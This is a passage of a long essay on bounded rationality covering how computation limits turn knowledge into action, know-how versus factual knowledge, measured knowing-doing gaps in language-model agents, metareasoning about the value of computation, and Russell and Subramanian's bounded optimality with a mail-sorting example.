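A telephone directory with a million names in alphabetical order contains the same facts as a copy sorted by number. In the alphabetical one, a reader can find a person's number in about 20 looks by halving the remaining names each time, but finding who has a given number may take a million looks. In the copy sorted by number, the second search takes about 20 looks and the first may take a million.

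The work argument generalizes from cases like this. An agent can do only a limited amount of work before it must act, and how much work it needs to choose an action depends on the form its information is in. So an agent can have information that determines the best action and still be unable to work out that action in time. Only a logically omniscient agent would avoid this problem.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, builds a definition of knowledge on this idea. It starts from a task, a standard of performance, and a limit on how much extra help the system may receive for the occasion. Let w be the least work with which the system, in its present state, can meet the standard. The system then knows how to do the task on a work budget of b if

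w ≤ b.

If someone can finish a crossword in an hour but not in a minute, then whether they know how to do it depends on how much time they have.

The definition has to limit outside help because a hint can replace work. In one of Sunehag's examples, a system has to find the only string of n bits that a given program accepts. The program determines the answer, so in one sense the system has all the information from the start. Testing one candidate after another can still take about 1.1 trillion tests for a 40-bit string, though a cleverer method might need fewer. Each correct leading bit that someone reveals halves the number of candidates, so about a million remain after 20 bits and one after 40.

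Sunehag uses the term "work-reducing information" for information a system has stored that lowers w, all else being equal. For example, the work an opening book saves a chess program is the difference between w with and without the book, given the same position, standard and outside help. This figure does not account for the work of compiling the book.

Such information can be a single shortcut rather than a long table of answers. For example, a program might simulate a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbor and 0 otherwise. If the program applies this rule step by step, it needs 524,800 updates to find what one cell will contain after 1,024 steps. But after two steps, a cell contains 1 exactly when its starting value differed from that of the cell two places to its right, because the cell between them affects the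 result twice and cancels out. The same cancellation happens each time the number of steps doubles. To find the cell's value after 1,024 steps, the program therefore only has to compare its starting value with that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. This shortcut follows from the rule, so by the usual standards of logic it adds nothing to what the program already knew.

This is the strongest of the three arguments. The hardness theorems support its main premise, since the problems they cover include every relevant fact. However, the argument does not show that agents need procedures rather than facts. Both telephone directories consist of facts, and so does a table that lists the best move in every chess endgame. An agent needs information from which it can work out an action with little computation, and either facts or procedures can provide that.

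Some philosophers would object that Sunehag is defining ability rather than knowledge, since a pianist with a broken wrist still knows how to play but can't. The review of Stanley's *Know How* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* suggests that many people have confused knowing how to do something with being able to do it. That seems a fair complaint about the word "knowledge", but an agent still needs the ability in order to act.

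The definition itself also has a problem, because it counts the least work a system can succeed with when given the most helpful hint within the limit. A system that acts partly at random may succeed quickly once and then fail nine times. Sunehag asks how large a budget such systems need to reach a required success rate. A system that succeeds on a tenth of its attempts needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, whereas one that succeeds on two fifths needs only five.

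### The execution argument

Robert Moore, an AI researcher, developed a formal theory of knowledge and action in the early 1980s. One of his examples is an agent that wants to open a safe. The agent knows that dialing the safe's combination will open it, but it can't do so unless it knows the combination. Moore therefore requires that the agent know the action under a description that it can execute, such as turning the dial to particular numbers. An agent without such a description can plan to get one, for instance by reading the combination off a slip of paper.

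Knowing which action is best is not enough for acting, because an agent may not know how to perform it. Choosing an action generally gives the agent a description of it. To act, the agent needs an operation that fits the description and that its body or machinery can perform.

In Moore's example, though, the agent is only missing another fact, the combination. If a sign on the safe instead gave the combination as the two prime factors of a certain 600-digit number, the agent would have all the information it needs but could not do the factoring, which is another instance of the work argument.

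Physical skills look like a better example of why facts are not enough. In *Acting on the truth*, published on Meaningness, the former AI researcher David Chapman complains that decision theory treats "taking" an action as a single step that needs no explanation. His main example is riding a bicycle. To turn left, a rider must first turn the wheel briefly to the right. All cyclists do this, but few know it, and many would deny it if asked. Someone who had studied the physics of bicycles for years without riding one would still fall many times while learning to ride.

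Chapman also cites the patient H.M., who could hardly form new memories of facts or events after brain surgery. H.M. got steadily better at drawing from a mirror, although before each session he insisted that he had never done anything like it. Chapman concludes that the brain stores skills and facts differently. Jason Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer replied in 2013 that H.M. still relied on knowing some facts, because the experimenters had to tell him what to do at the start of every session. Both sides seem partly right, since practice had given H.M. an ability that he could not report, but he could use it only after understanding an instruction.

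In the 1980s Philip Agre and Chapman wrote programs that played video games with, in Chapman's words, "unambiguously zero propositional knowledge". The best known, Pengi (1987), controlled a penguin that kicks blocks of ice at bees. The program had no map of the game and made no plans. A fixed circuit chose each move from what the program's simulated vision picked out at that moment, such as the bee it was chasing. Pengi is good evidence that an agent can act sensibly in a fast and uncertain world without consulting any stored facts, although Agre and Chapman used many facts about the game to design the circuit.

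Much of the difficulty in riding a bicycle is speed, which the work argument already covers. Chapman points out that neurons are slow, and that a rider who hits a bump has no time to deduce a response from physics. A computer with a good physical model can calculate steering corrections many times a second, and engineers have built bicycles that balance this way. However fast it computes, every agent needs some operations that it performs without working out how, such as contracting a muscle or changing a motor's voltage. As with the regress argument, this set of operations can be small.

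### Can know-how be reduced to facts?

Stanley and Williamson argue that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a particular way of riding is a way for you to ride one. A spectator who points at a cyclist may know that too, so they add that the rider must know it under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means thinking of the way of riding as something to do. Critics doubt that this addition explains anything, and Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, finds no reason to take the proposal seriously. *Knowing That as Knowing How*, by Piccinini and Hetherington, instead explains knowing that in terms of knowing how. On this account, knowing that it is raining consists in knowing how to represent the rain, base the representation on the rain itself, and use it to guide action when needed.

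For an agent with limited computation, it matters very little whether know-how is a kind of factual knowledge, because using it takes the same amount of computation either way. Even if the cyclist's know-how is knowledge of a fact, it is in a form that the cyclist's muscles can use within a fraction of a second, whereas the physics student knows related facts in a form that takes far too long to use.

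AI researchers had a similar dispute in the 1970s about whether to give programs their knowledge as procedures or as declarations. Terry Winograd, who had written a program that moved toy blocks, was sympathetic to procedures. The blog post *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* quotes him remarking in 1975 that knowledge about building stacks most naturally takes the form of a program that builds them. Robert Kowalski answered that one can read the same sentence as a declaration or as a procedure. For example, "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z" states a fact, but it also gives a method for finding a grandparent of Z, which is to find a parent of Z and then a parent of that person. The programming language Prolog runs such sentences directly. With a general procedure to run them, they can replace any program.

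Any skill a program has can be written down as facts, but the choice of facts affects how much computation it takes to use them. For example, the sorted version of a list is a rearrangement of it in alphabetical order. This definition is correct, but a computer that applies it literally to 20 names may have to try 2.4 × 10^18 rearrangements. Another set of sentences describes how to sort each half of the list and merge the results, which takes at most 69 comparisons. Kowalski summed this up in 1979 as "algorithm = logic + control", where control is the way a system uses its facts. Changing the control can also change how much computation the same facts take to use.

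In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) says that the dispute over whether to store knowledge as facts or as rules ended when everyone decided the choice was a matter of convenience. He thinks the choice also affects how an agent performs. Someone who believes that an appliance won't start if it is unplugged still has to infer that the plug is worth checking. An expert with the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug" doesn't have to make that inference, and is therefore faster and makes different mistakes.

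Cummins also distinguishes rules stored in a system's memory from rules that are only part of the program it runs. The system can use a rule in memory as a premise in reasoning and test it against evidence, but it can only execute a rule that is part of its program. So an agent that turns its knowledge into procedures gains speed but may lose the ability to notice when a procedure is out of date.

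The psychologist John Anderson combined the two formats in his ACT theory, which he extended to the learning of skills in 1982. In this theory, people first store new knowledge as facts. A few general-purpose procedures fetch each fact from memory and work out what it implies for the next step, which is slow and puts a heavy load on short-term memory. With practice, the mind compiles the knowledge by merging steps that regularly follow one another and building the facts into the procedure, so that it no longer has to fetch them. Someone who has just learned a friend's telephone number recalls it digit by digit and presses each key in turn. After enough calls, they have a single procedure for calling that friend and may be able to dial the number without being able to recite it.

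ACT needs only a small built-in interpreter, as the regress argument requires, and it explains why using the same knowledge takes less computation after practice. It is less clear whether experts use compiled rules. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) see no reason to think that a beginner's rules play any part in expert performance, and they point out that experts who go back to the rules become halting and clumsy. But ACT predicts this too, since going back to the rules would mean interpreting facts again.

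### Language models that know one thing and do another

Researchers can rarely find out everything a person knows when they act badly. Language models are easier to study because researchers can ask the same model many questions about the same situation. Several groups have found what they call a knowing-doing gap, in which a model correctly says what to do and then does something else.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 27B, a fairly small Google model, on a game of repeatedly choosing among buttons with unknown average payoffs. A standard method scores each button by adding its average payoff so far to a bonus that is larger the less often the player has tried it, then presses the button with the highest score. The model had to write out this method, calculate the scores and then choose, for 50 rounds in each of 64 games. It identified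 the right button in 87% of cases. Even after a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Training smaller versions of the model with rewards made them explore more and narrowed the gap between identifying the right button and pressing it.

Smaller models often fail earlier, because they don't work out the right option at all. *PaperGuide* (2026) describes a similar test in which Qwen2.5-7B worked out the right option in only 13.7% of steps and then chose it in about two fifths of those steps. Calculating better would help that model more than acting on its results more consistently.

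*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task that required no planning. The models received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, they had to look up the number for a given word and add it to a running total. Nearly all of them got the first step right. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

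Small error rates add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting through n steps without a mistake is p^n. With p = 0.99, that chance falls to one half after 69 steps, and with p = 0.999, after 693. The models did worse than this formula predicts, because their own earlier mistakes in their input made further mistakes more likely.

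Models trained to reason in writing before answering did not get worse when their history contained errors. In a test where the model received all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could manage no more than six. These results are strong evidence against the conclusion of *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), based on failures at tasks such as comparing 9.9 with 9.11, that models trained to predict text can never execute procedures reliably. They fit the work argument much better, since models that can do more computation before they answer can act on far more of what they know.

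*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The study had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to fetch a key and open a door. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and the value it placed on each position from its choices. They then calculated how much value its actions lost compared with the best action for those beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, although its estimated beliefs about its position became less precise. However, the estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's actions in new situations before reasoning and 45% after, so some of the apparent gap may come from measuring its preferences badly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a gap in GPT-5.4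 mini that largely closes in games with two possible actions and reopens in games with three.

Agents also depart from plans they have just made. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, asked three models to write a plan and then carry it out one action at a time. On three of four sets of tasks, the agents completed the planned steps in order in 12% to 45% of attempts, and they almost never did so when the plan had more than ten steps. When a separate program controlled the order of the steps, success on a set of simulated household tasks rose from 48% to 92%. Leaving a plan is sometimes sensible, though, and this gain may not come entirely from sticking to the plan, because the arrangement that did best on these tasks also tried several plans and picked the one that had gone best, which takes extra computation.

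Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) made the most careful attempt to measure knowing and acting separately, in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*. They tested GPT-6.1, which reasons first, and 17 fast systems, most of which choose from a list of options in a single pass and write no reasoning. Each system answered factual questions about a situation and, separately, chose the next action. For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of the wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly.

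That figure overstates the gap for the strongest model, GPT-6.1. Li and colleagues looked ahead to the end of each task in three simulated worlds and found that many of the model's supposed errors were as good as the official answer. Of the errors it made after reading correctly, this was true of 34% in one world, 64% in another and 96% in the third. The factual questions may also have left out something the decision required.

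Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations in which the facts determine the correct action. Each came with a log of events and four rules in order of priority, and the system had to apply the first rule whose condition held. JEV, a commercial model, answered the relevant factual questions almost perfectly, but chose the right action from the log in 79% of cases. It chose correctly in 97% of cases when its own earlier answers were added to the log, and in every case when it received a bare list of the facts. A few lines of ordinary code that applied the rules to JEV's answers chose correctly in 99.6% of cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar remedy for models that can write a correct algorithm but not follow it, in which a conventional interpreter runs the algorithm.

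GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 93% of these situations, and most of its errors came from misreading the log. Adding its own answers hardly helped, because it repeated the same misreadings.

On ordinary household tasks, where nobody had written down the rules, JEV needed help with planning more than it needed extra facts. Its accuracy was 72%, and a full set of correct facts about what it was holding, where it had been and where it had last seen each object added only about five percentage points. Giving it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or heating it, did part of the planning for it and added 16 points. JEV could name the right sub-goal itself only two thirds of the time.

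## How can an agent decide how long to think?

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, use the following case to argue that standard decision theory is incomplete. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson gives the right answer to a logic problem by noon, which is seconds away. Watson has never seen the problem before, and experienced logicians need hours to solve it. He then learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. He can look at the note, which takes a tiny effort, or answer without looking. Looking is plainly reasonable, but the standard theory counts it as a mistake.

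The answer to the problem is a truth of logic, and the axioms of probability give every truth of logic a probability of 1. If Watson's credences (his degrees of belief) obey the axioms, he is already certain of the answer. He would learn nothing from the note, so reading it is not worth even a tiny effort. A logically omniscient agent, one who is already certain of every truth of logic, gains nothing by thinking either. So under a theory that assumes logical omniscience, the best amount of time to spend thinking is always zero.

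Savage saw this difficulty in his own theory. In 1967 he remarked that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. He suspected that allowing for the cost of computing would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it. The philosopher Ian Hacking responded the same year by loosening the theory so that a statement counts as possible for a person until that person knows it is false.

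### Being unsure about logic

It is hard to know how far to loosen it. Nobody should expect Watson to see through the logic problem at once, but he would be irrational to think "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny". Elga and Rayo prove that no requirement on a single set of credences can separate the two cases. Suppose that whenever one sentence obviously entails another, Watson must give the second at least as much credence as the first. Now take any chain of sentences A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ in which each obviously entails the next. If q(A) is his credence in A, then

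q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

and so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). Watson must therefore respect the entailment from the first sentence to the last, however long the chain and however surprising its end. Many proofs and calculations have this form, with steps that anyone can check and a result that nobody could have guessed.

Elga and Rayo propose giving an agent several sets of credences for different circumstances. Someone stuck on a six-letter crossword entry ending in MT may know how to spell "dreamt", and would say yes at once if asked whether it ends in MT. Elga and Rayo represent this person by a table with one coherent set of credences for when the word is on their mind and another for when it is not. Their "fragmented choice rule" is to maximize expected utility using the credences for one's present circumstances. Just before noon, Watson's credences do not identify the answer, so the note is worth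 a great deal to him.

The same table can represent a train of thought. In another example, an associate of Moriarty's offers Watson, for £5, a bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. One half of the sentence means "it is sunny" and the other half means "it is windy and not sunny", so the sentence cannot be true, but Watson does not see this immediately. He learns how each part works, one at a time, and his probability for the whole sentence eventually falls to zero. At every stage he could instead have stopped and bought the bet. The fragmented choice rule applies to the choice of whether to keep thinking as it does to any other choice.

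This makes sense of Watson, but it still requires his probabilities within each row of the table to fit together for whatever sentences he has in mind. Elga and Rayo credit Sinan Dogramaci with an example of how demanding that is. A poker player who gives 4/52 to an ace, 13/52 to a heart and 1/52 to the ace of hearts must immediately give 16/52 to "an ace or a heart", though many sensible players would need a moment to work that out. It is also unclear how finely to divide the circumstances. With a row for every situation, the table would be little more than a list of what the agent does.

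Another approach keeps one set of probabilities and requires only that they improve with time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a probability of 20% means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 20 cents. Roughly, the reasoner is acceptable if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking a limited sum. Suppose the reasoner keeps giving remote digits of π a 20% chance of being a 7. A trader who sells a share in each of these predictions pays out on about one in ten and makes an average of ten cents a share. If no fast method predicts the digits, the reasoner must lower its price to about ten cents to stop this.

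Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this standard, and proved that it learns many mathematical patterns long before it can check the individual cases. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and note that it does not choose what to think about. It also cannot generally forecast how long a question will take. They prove that no computable function gives, for every provable sentence, a time by which the algorithm will assign it a probability near 1. Such a function would let a program determine whether any given sentence is provable, roughly by running the algorithm until that time and checking the probability, but no program can determine this for every sentence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists the lack of useful estimates of how much computation a task needs as a gap in the theory.

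Oesterheld and colleagues, whose bet on a digit of π came up earlier, set a standard for choices instead of beliefs. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and considers a set of hypotheses, each of which is a program that recommends an option and forecasts its reward. The agent must not, on average, expect more reward than it gets. If a hypothesis keeps forecasting more than the agent expects, the agent may keep rejecting it only if it has repeatedly tested the hypothesis's advice and the total shortfall between forecast and actual rewards keeps growing. An agent can meet this standard by running an auction. The hypothesis with the highest bid controls the next choice, pays the reward it forecast and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that habitually forecasts too much runs out of money. If such an agent is repeatedly offered a choice between a remote digit of π and a sure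 payment, it learns to take the digit when the payment is below 0.5 and the payment when it is above.

If all the hypotheses run within some time limit, the agent needs only slightly more time than that limit, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. But the agent is required to choose well only in the long run, and it may bet badly for a very long time first. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell an agent how best to spend, for example, ten hours of computing on any given problem. An agent with a deadline needs a rougher method.

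### What a computation is worth

The usual method is to treat a computation as an action, with a cost and an uncertain benefit. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace it to 1968, when James Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good proposed it independently. Good later gave the name "type II rationality" to maximizing expected utility with the cost of thinking included. Eric Horvitz, and Stuart Russell with Eric Wefald, developed the idea for AI programs in the 1980s. Reasoning about which computations to perform, and when to stop, now goes by the name of metareasoning. Its central quantity is

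value of computation = expected value of the best option after computing − value of the best option now − cost of computing.

Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is worth 16 with probability 1/4 or 5.33 with probability 3/4, so the agent estimates B at the average, 8. A computation would show which value is correct. Without computing, the agent takes A and gets 10. If it computes, it takes B when B is worth 16 and A otherwise, and expects 1/4 × 16 + 3/4 × 10 = 11.5. The computation is therefore worth doing if the time it takes reduces the agent's payoff by less than 1.5.

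A computation is valuable only if it might change the agent's choice. If it could only show that B was worth 9 or 7, it would be worth nothing. So the value of thinking about one option depends on the others. Suppose C is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, D is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the agent can also fall back on something worth exactly 0. Working out C's value adds 0.25 to the expected result. Working out D's adds nothing, since the agent would take D either way. If the fallback is instead worth 1, working out C's value still adds 0.25, but working out D's now adds 0.375. Hay and colleagues use this example to show that an agent cannot decide what to think about by scoring each option independently of the others.

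Go programs did use scores of this kind to choose which moves to simulate. They used the method for pressing buttons with unknown payoffs, which adds a bonus for options that the player has seldom tried. Hay and colleagues object that pressing a bad button means giving up a better payoff, whereas simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. The button method therefore simulates poor-looking moves too few times, and it has no rule for when to stop. Hay and colleagues found that methods based on the value of computation outperformed it in tests on both single choices and Go.

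Within the same framework, Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations under the best possible policy is at most the value of knowing everything relevant divided by the utility lost to each computation. In the example with A and B, knowing B's exact value is worth 1.5. If the agent had to learn that value through small steps that each reduced utility by 0.1, it should expect to take no more than 15 steps.

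An unlucky agent may still think for longer than the decision justifies. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the uncertain option with little computation. After one success and one failure, it is as unsure as when it began, so if simulating was the right choice at the start, it still is. After a long enough run of balanced results, the total computation would outweigh anything the agent could have gained by choosing better, even though it never made a mistake. Such runs are rare, and the best policy eventually stops with probability 1.

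### Looking one step ahead

To find the best policy, an agent must consider every sequence of computations that might follow the next one. A common shortcut is to assume the next computation will be the last, and to perform it if its value is positive on that assumption.

This shortcut fails when computations are useful only together. Suppose A is still worth 10, and B depends on two calculations that each give 0 or 1 with equal probability. B is worth 16 if the results match and 0 if they differ. Each calculation reduces the agent's total utility by 1. After one calculation, the agent's estimate of B is still 8, so the calculation appears to be a waste. After both, the agent chooses B half the time and A half the time, for an expected value of 13. That is 3 more than A alone, which exceeds the 2 lost to calculating. An agent that looks only one step ahead never does the first calculation,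 although it would do the second if the first were already done.

An agent that uses the shortcut can also start in the wrong place. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot at the edge of a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. The wrong move destroys the robot, so it must be certain what the gap is before it descends or jumps. It can check whether it is indoors, which confirms a staircase half the time when there is one. It can also drop a small object and listen, or see whether it can walk around the gap, but neither of these tests is enough on its own to show which move is safe. With time for one test, the robot should check whether it is indoors, for an expected utility of 1/3. With time for two, it should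 drop the object first and choose the second test based on the result, which gives 5/12. If it follows the shortcut and begins with the best single test, the indoor check, it still gets only 1/3. The robot's tests are observations, but the same mathematics applies to choosing computations.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule favors another computation, the best policy does too, so the rule may stop too early but never too late. *Learning to select computations* (2017) adds that the rule is optimal when every computation improves the choice by less than the one before. That assumption is reasonable for refining a delivery route, but bad for finding a proof, which is often useless until the last step, or for evaluating a chess sacrifice that looks like a blunder for three moves.

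Hay and colleagues propose a compromise, the "blinkered" rule, under which an agent considers any number of further computations about one option while ignoring computations about the rest. An agent using this rule would find the gain of 3 in the case of the two matching results. However, the rule requires more computation than the one-step rule and does not apply directly to plans with several steps.

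### Deciding whether to decide

All these rules take computation themselves. To learn that computing was worth up to 1.5, the agent had to know the computation's possible results and their probabilities, and then do a sum. It could first have worked out whether that sum was worth doing, and before that, whether working that out was worthwhile.

Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, argues that even the lowest level of this regress is puzzling. An agent at a fork can go Left, go Right, or Calculate, which means working out the expected utilities of Left and Right and then taking the better. Suppose Left has an expected utility of 6, Right has 4, and calculating costs 1. If the agent thinks that calculating would lead it Left with probability p, the expected utility of Calculate is

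6p + 4(1 − p) − 1,

which is never more than 5. Going Left straight away is better, whatever p is. The argument works for any numbers, so it seems that nobody should ever calculate an expected utility.

The argument assumes that the result of the calculation is independent of how good the options are. A bet on a multiplication shows what happens without that assumption. Suppose a ticket costs £4 and pays £10 if 87 × 93 is more than 8,100. Someone who has not done the multiplication might think this as likely as not, and would expect to gain £1 by buying the ticket. By multiplying first, and buying only if the product is large enough, they can expect 1/2 × £6 = £3. The multiplication is worth up to £2 of effort to them. (It comes to 8,091, so they would keep their £4.)

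Expected utilities are also products and sums. An agent that knows all its probabilities and utilities but has not yet done the arithmetic is in the same position as the bettor, because it would learn something from the result. This diagnosis seems right, and Schwarz considers a version of it. An ideal agent would already know the result and would never calculate. Agents that have reason to calculate are incoherent, since they are unsure of something that follows from what they believe. Schwarz points out that for incoherent agents, maximizing expected utility is no longer obviously the right standard, even for choosing whether to calculate. Elga and Rayo's table is one attempt to restore the standard, by making the agent coherent within each row.

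Schwarz also considers the reply that Calculate is a way of deciding, so the agent should compare it with other ways of deciding, such as trusting its instincts, rather than with Left and Right. But people at a fork can apparently just go left. If they had to choose a way of deciding first, they would need a way of making that choice, and so on without end. Ryle's argument about considering truths before acting uses the same kind of regress.

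Deciding how to divide computing time among problems is only one level of the regress, but it may already be hard. Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a newspaper company that receives its orders at midnight and must have delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. It knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for example by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it could save 4 by spending all six on the third city, which gets no time in the five-hour plan. Dividing up the time in this way is NP-complete in general, even with perfect forecasts. It can be done in polynomial time if every extra hour saves less than the one before, but many algorithms don't meet this condition because they need a long setup before they improve anything.

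This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the problem is hard only for an agent that divides its time very finely. If the company divides the night into whole hours, there are only 21 ways to share five of them among three cities, and it can try them all. Conitzer and Sandholm's other results are more discouraging. Choosing which of several actions to evaluate first is NP-hard, even if each evaluation takes one step and can only return −1, 0 or 1. Choosing a series of tests to identify the situation, as the robot does, is PSPACE-hard. Conitzer and Sandholm do not offer these results as an argument against metareasoning, and the results, like other hardness theorems, concern the worst case. But the results do show that metareasoning is not always easy.

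Economists had a different worry about the regress. Many of their models of limited rationality assume that people choose the best decision procedure given the time and effort it takes to use, which seems to bring back at a higher level the perfect rationality that the model was meant to remove. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) continues the regress through infinitely many levels and beyond. The resulting model describes how the agent perceives all its options, including every way of refining its own perceptions. The agent in this model must choose the option it perceives as best, so Lipman concludes that models of limited rationality are not inconsistent. This answers the economists' worry, but it doesn't help someone deciding which road to take, because they cannot go through infinitely many levels to find out which option they perceive as best.

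### Stopping without calculating when to stop

In practice, an agent has to stop the regress by doing something at some level without first calculating that it should. Simon's answer was satisficing, which Russell and Subramanian describe as setting an "aspiration level" in advance and deliberating until the agent finds a solution that meets it.

Suppose someone is looking for a flat. Each flat is worth anything from 0 to 100 to them, with every value equally likely, and each viewing costs 2. If they take the first flat worth at least x, then on average they need 100/(100 − x) viewings and end up with a flat worth (100 + x)/2. The best aspiration level x is 80, which takes five viewings on average and leaves 90 − 10 = 80 after costs. No other way of searching does better than satisficing here.

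| Aspiration level | Average number of viewings | Average result after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (take the first flat) | 1 | 48 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 75 |
| 80 | 5 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 75 |
| 99 | 100 | −100.5 |

Setting the level needs thought too, but not much. Any level from 60 to 90 gives the searcher at least 75, and finding the exact best one could add no more than 5. Each further step in the regress often has less at stake, which is a good practical reason to stop early. A level of 99 would work very badly, though, and satisficing itself does not rule it out. Simon suggested in the 1950s that people adjust the level as they go, raising it when good options are easy to find and lowering it when they are not. Russell and Subramanian grant that his work on satisficing helps to describe real decision-makers, but object that it never led to a general account of what agents should do.

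Another way to stop is to estimate the value of computation crudely, without asking whether the estimate was worth making. The one-step rule does this. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) observes that thinking optimally at one level takes a great deal of computation at the level above, but that some metareasoning can still do better than either none or a full calculation. A typical chess program uses even less metareasoning. It divides its remaining time by the expected number of moves left, and spends longer on a move if its top choice keeps changing as it searches deeper.

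The regress also ends if an agent can choose well without calculating, as Schwarz argued about habits. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, gives the example of a traveler who copies a companion with the same tastes and better knowledge of the place. Elga and Rayo intend their choice rule as a standard for judging Watson from outside, so he does not have to multiply probabilities by utilities himself. By this standard, someone who always thinks for ten seconds may be thinking for exactly the right time. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, notes that the probabilities and utilities in such an assessment need not be the agent's own. The standard is coherent and ends the regress, but we can only use it to judge habits of thinking, and it does not supply any. Elga and Rayo admit that at some point an agent must simply "plump for an alternative".

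Training can give a program good habits about how long to think. A designer can have the program try both quick answers and long reasoning on many practice problems, and reinforce whichever scores better after a deduction for the time used. The program then doesn't have to calculate the value of computation when it meets a new problem, because its training did the equivalent in advance. This is a sensible use of computation if later problems resemble the practice ones. But if a hard problem looks easy, the program may answer at once and never detect that it should have thought longer.

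## Can rationality be required of the program instead of each action?

A designer who trains a program to think for a sensible length of time judges it by its results over many problems, not by whether each decision was the best one available. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian based a definition of rationality on this standard. Under their definition, an agent is rational if it runs the best program its machine can run, even though that program will sometimes choose a worse action than unlimited computation would have found.

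### The best program for a machine

Let f be a policy in which "nothing yet" counts as an action, so that it also describes an agent that is still thinking. Let V(f, E) be the expected utility of behaving as f describes in a set of environments E, with each environment weighted by its probability. A perfectly rational agent has the policy

f* = the f that maximizes V(f, E), out of all possible policies.

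Many of these policies are ones that no machine could carry out in time. Now take a particular machine M, and let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of running program l on it, including the effects of any delay. A bounded-optimal agent runs

l* = the l that maximizes V(l, M, E), out of all programs that M can run.

A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them does at least as well as all the others. An agent can therefore always meet the standard of running the best program its machine can hold. Often no agent can choose every action by expected utility, since, for example, a chess program that searched every line of play to the end would run out of time and lose.

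Bounded optimality also ends the regress about deciding how long to think. Any time the program spends on that decision is part of its running time, so V already includes its effect.

But the definition doesn't help anyone find the program. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. One of them must have the best expected score in tournament chess, but Russell and Subramanian don't identify it.

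### Sorting the mail

The best program can be found for a much simpler agent, a machine that reads handwritten zip codes and sends each letter to a bin. The machine has several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine sorts the current one using the answer of the most accurate network that has finished, or rejects it if none has. A program here is a list of networks to run in order.

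If the time until the next letter is always the same, the best program runs only the most accurate network that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but every second reduces the payoff by c, the best program runs only the network with the highest accuracy minus c times its running time.

When letters arrive irregularly, running several networks can be better than running one. Suppose a fast network takes 2 seconds and reads 50% of the codes correctly, while a slow one takes 5 seconds and reads 90% correctly. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds.

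| Program | Share of letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Fast network only | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Slow network only | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Fast, then slow | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.52 |

In the last program, the fast network finishes after 2 seconds and the slow one after 7, so the machine uses the fast answer 50% of the time and the slow answer 30% of the time.

Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter with 40 networks. At the best rate of work, about six letters a minute, the best sequence earned about 7% more than the best single network on the same hardware. Its lead grew as arrivals became less regular. They suggest that an agent with limited computation should have a range of default responses, from crude to sophisticated.

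Even for this machine, the designer has to do some calculation. Russell and Subramanian prove that the networks can always run in order of increasing accuracy without loss, but fixing the order still leaves 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible programs. Dynamic programming finds the best one in roughly a million steps.

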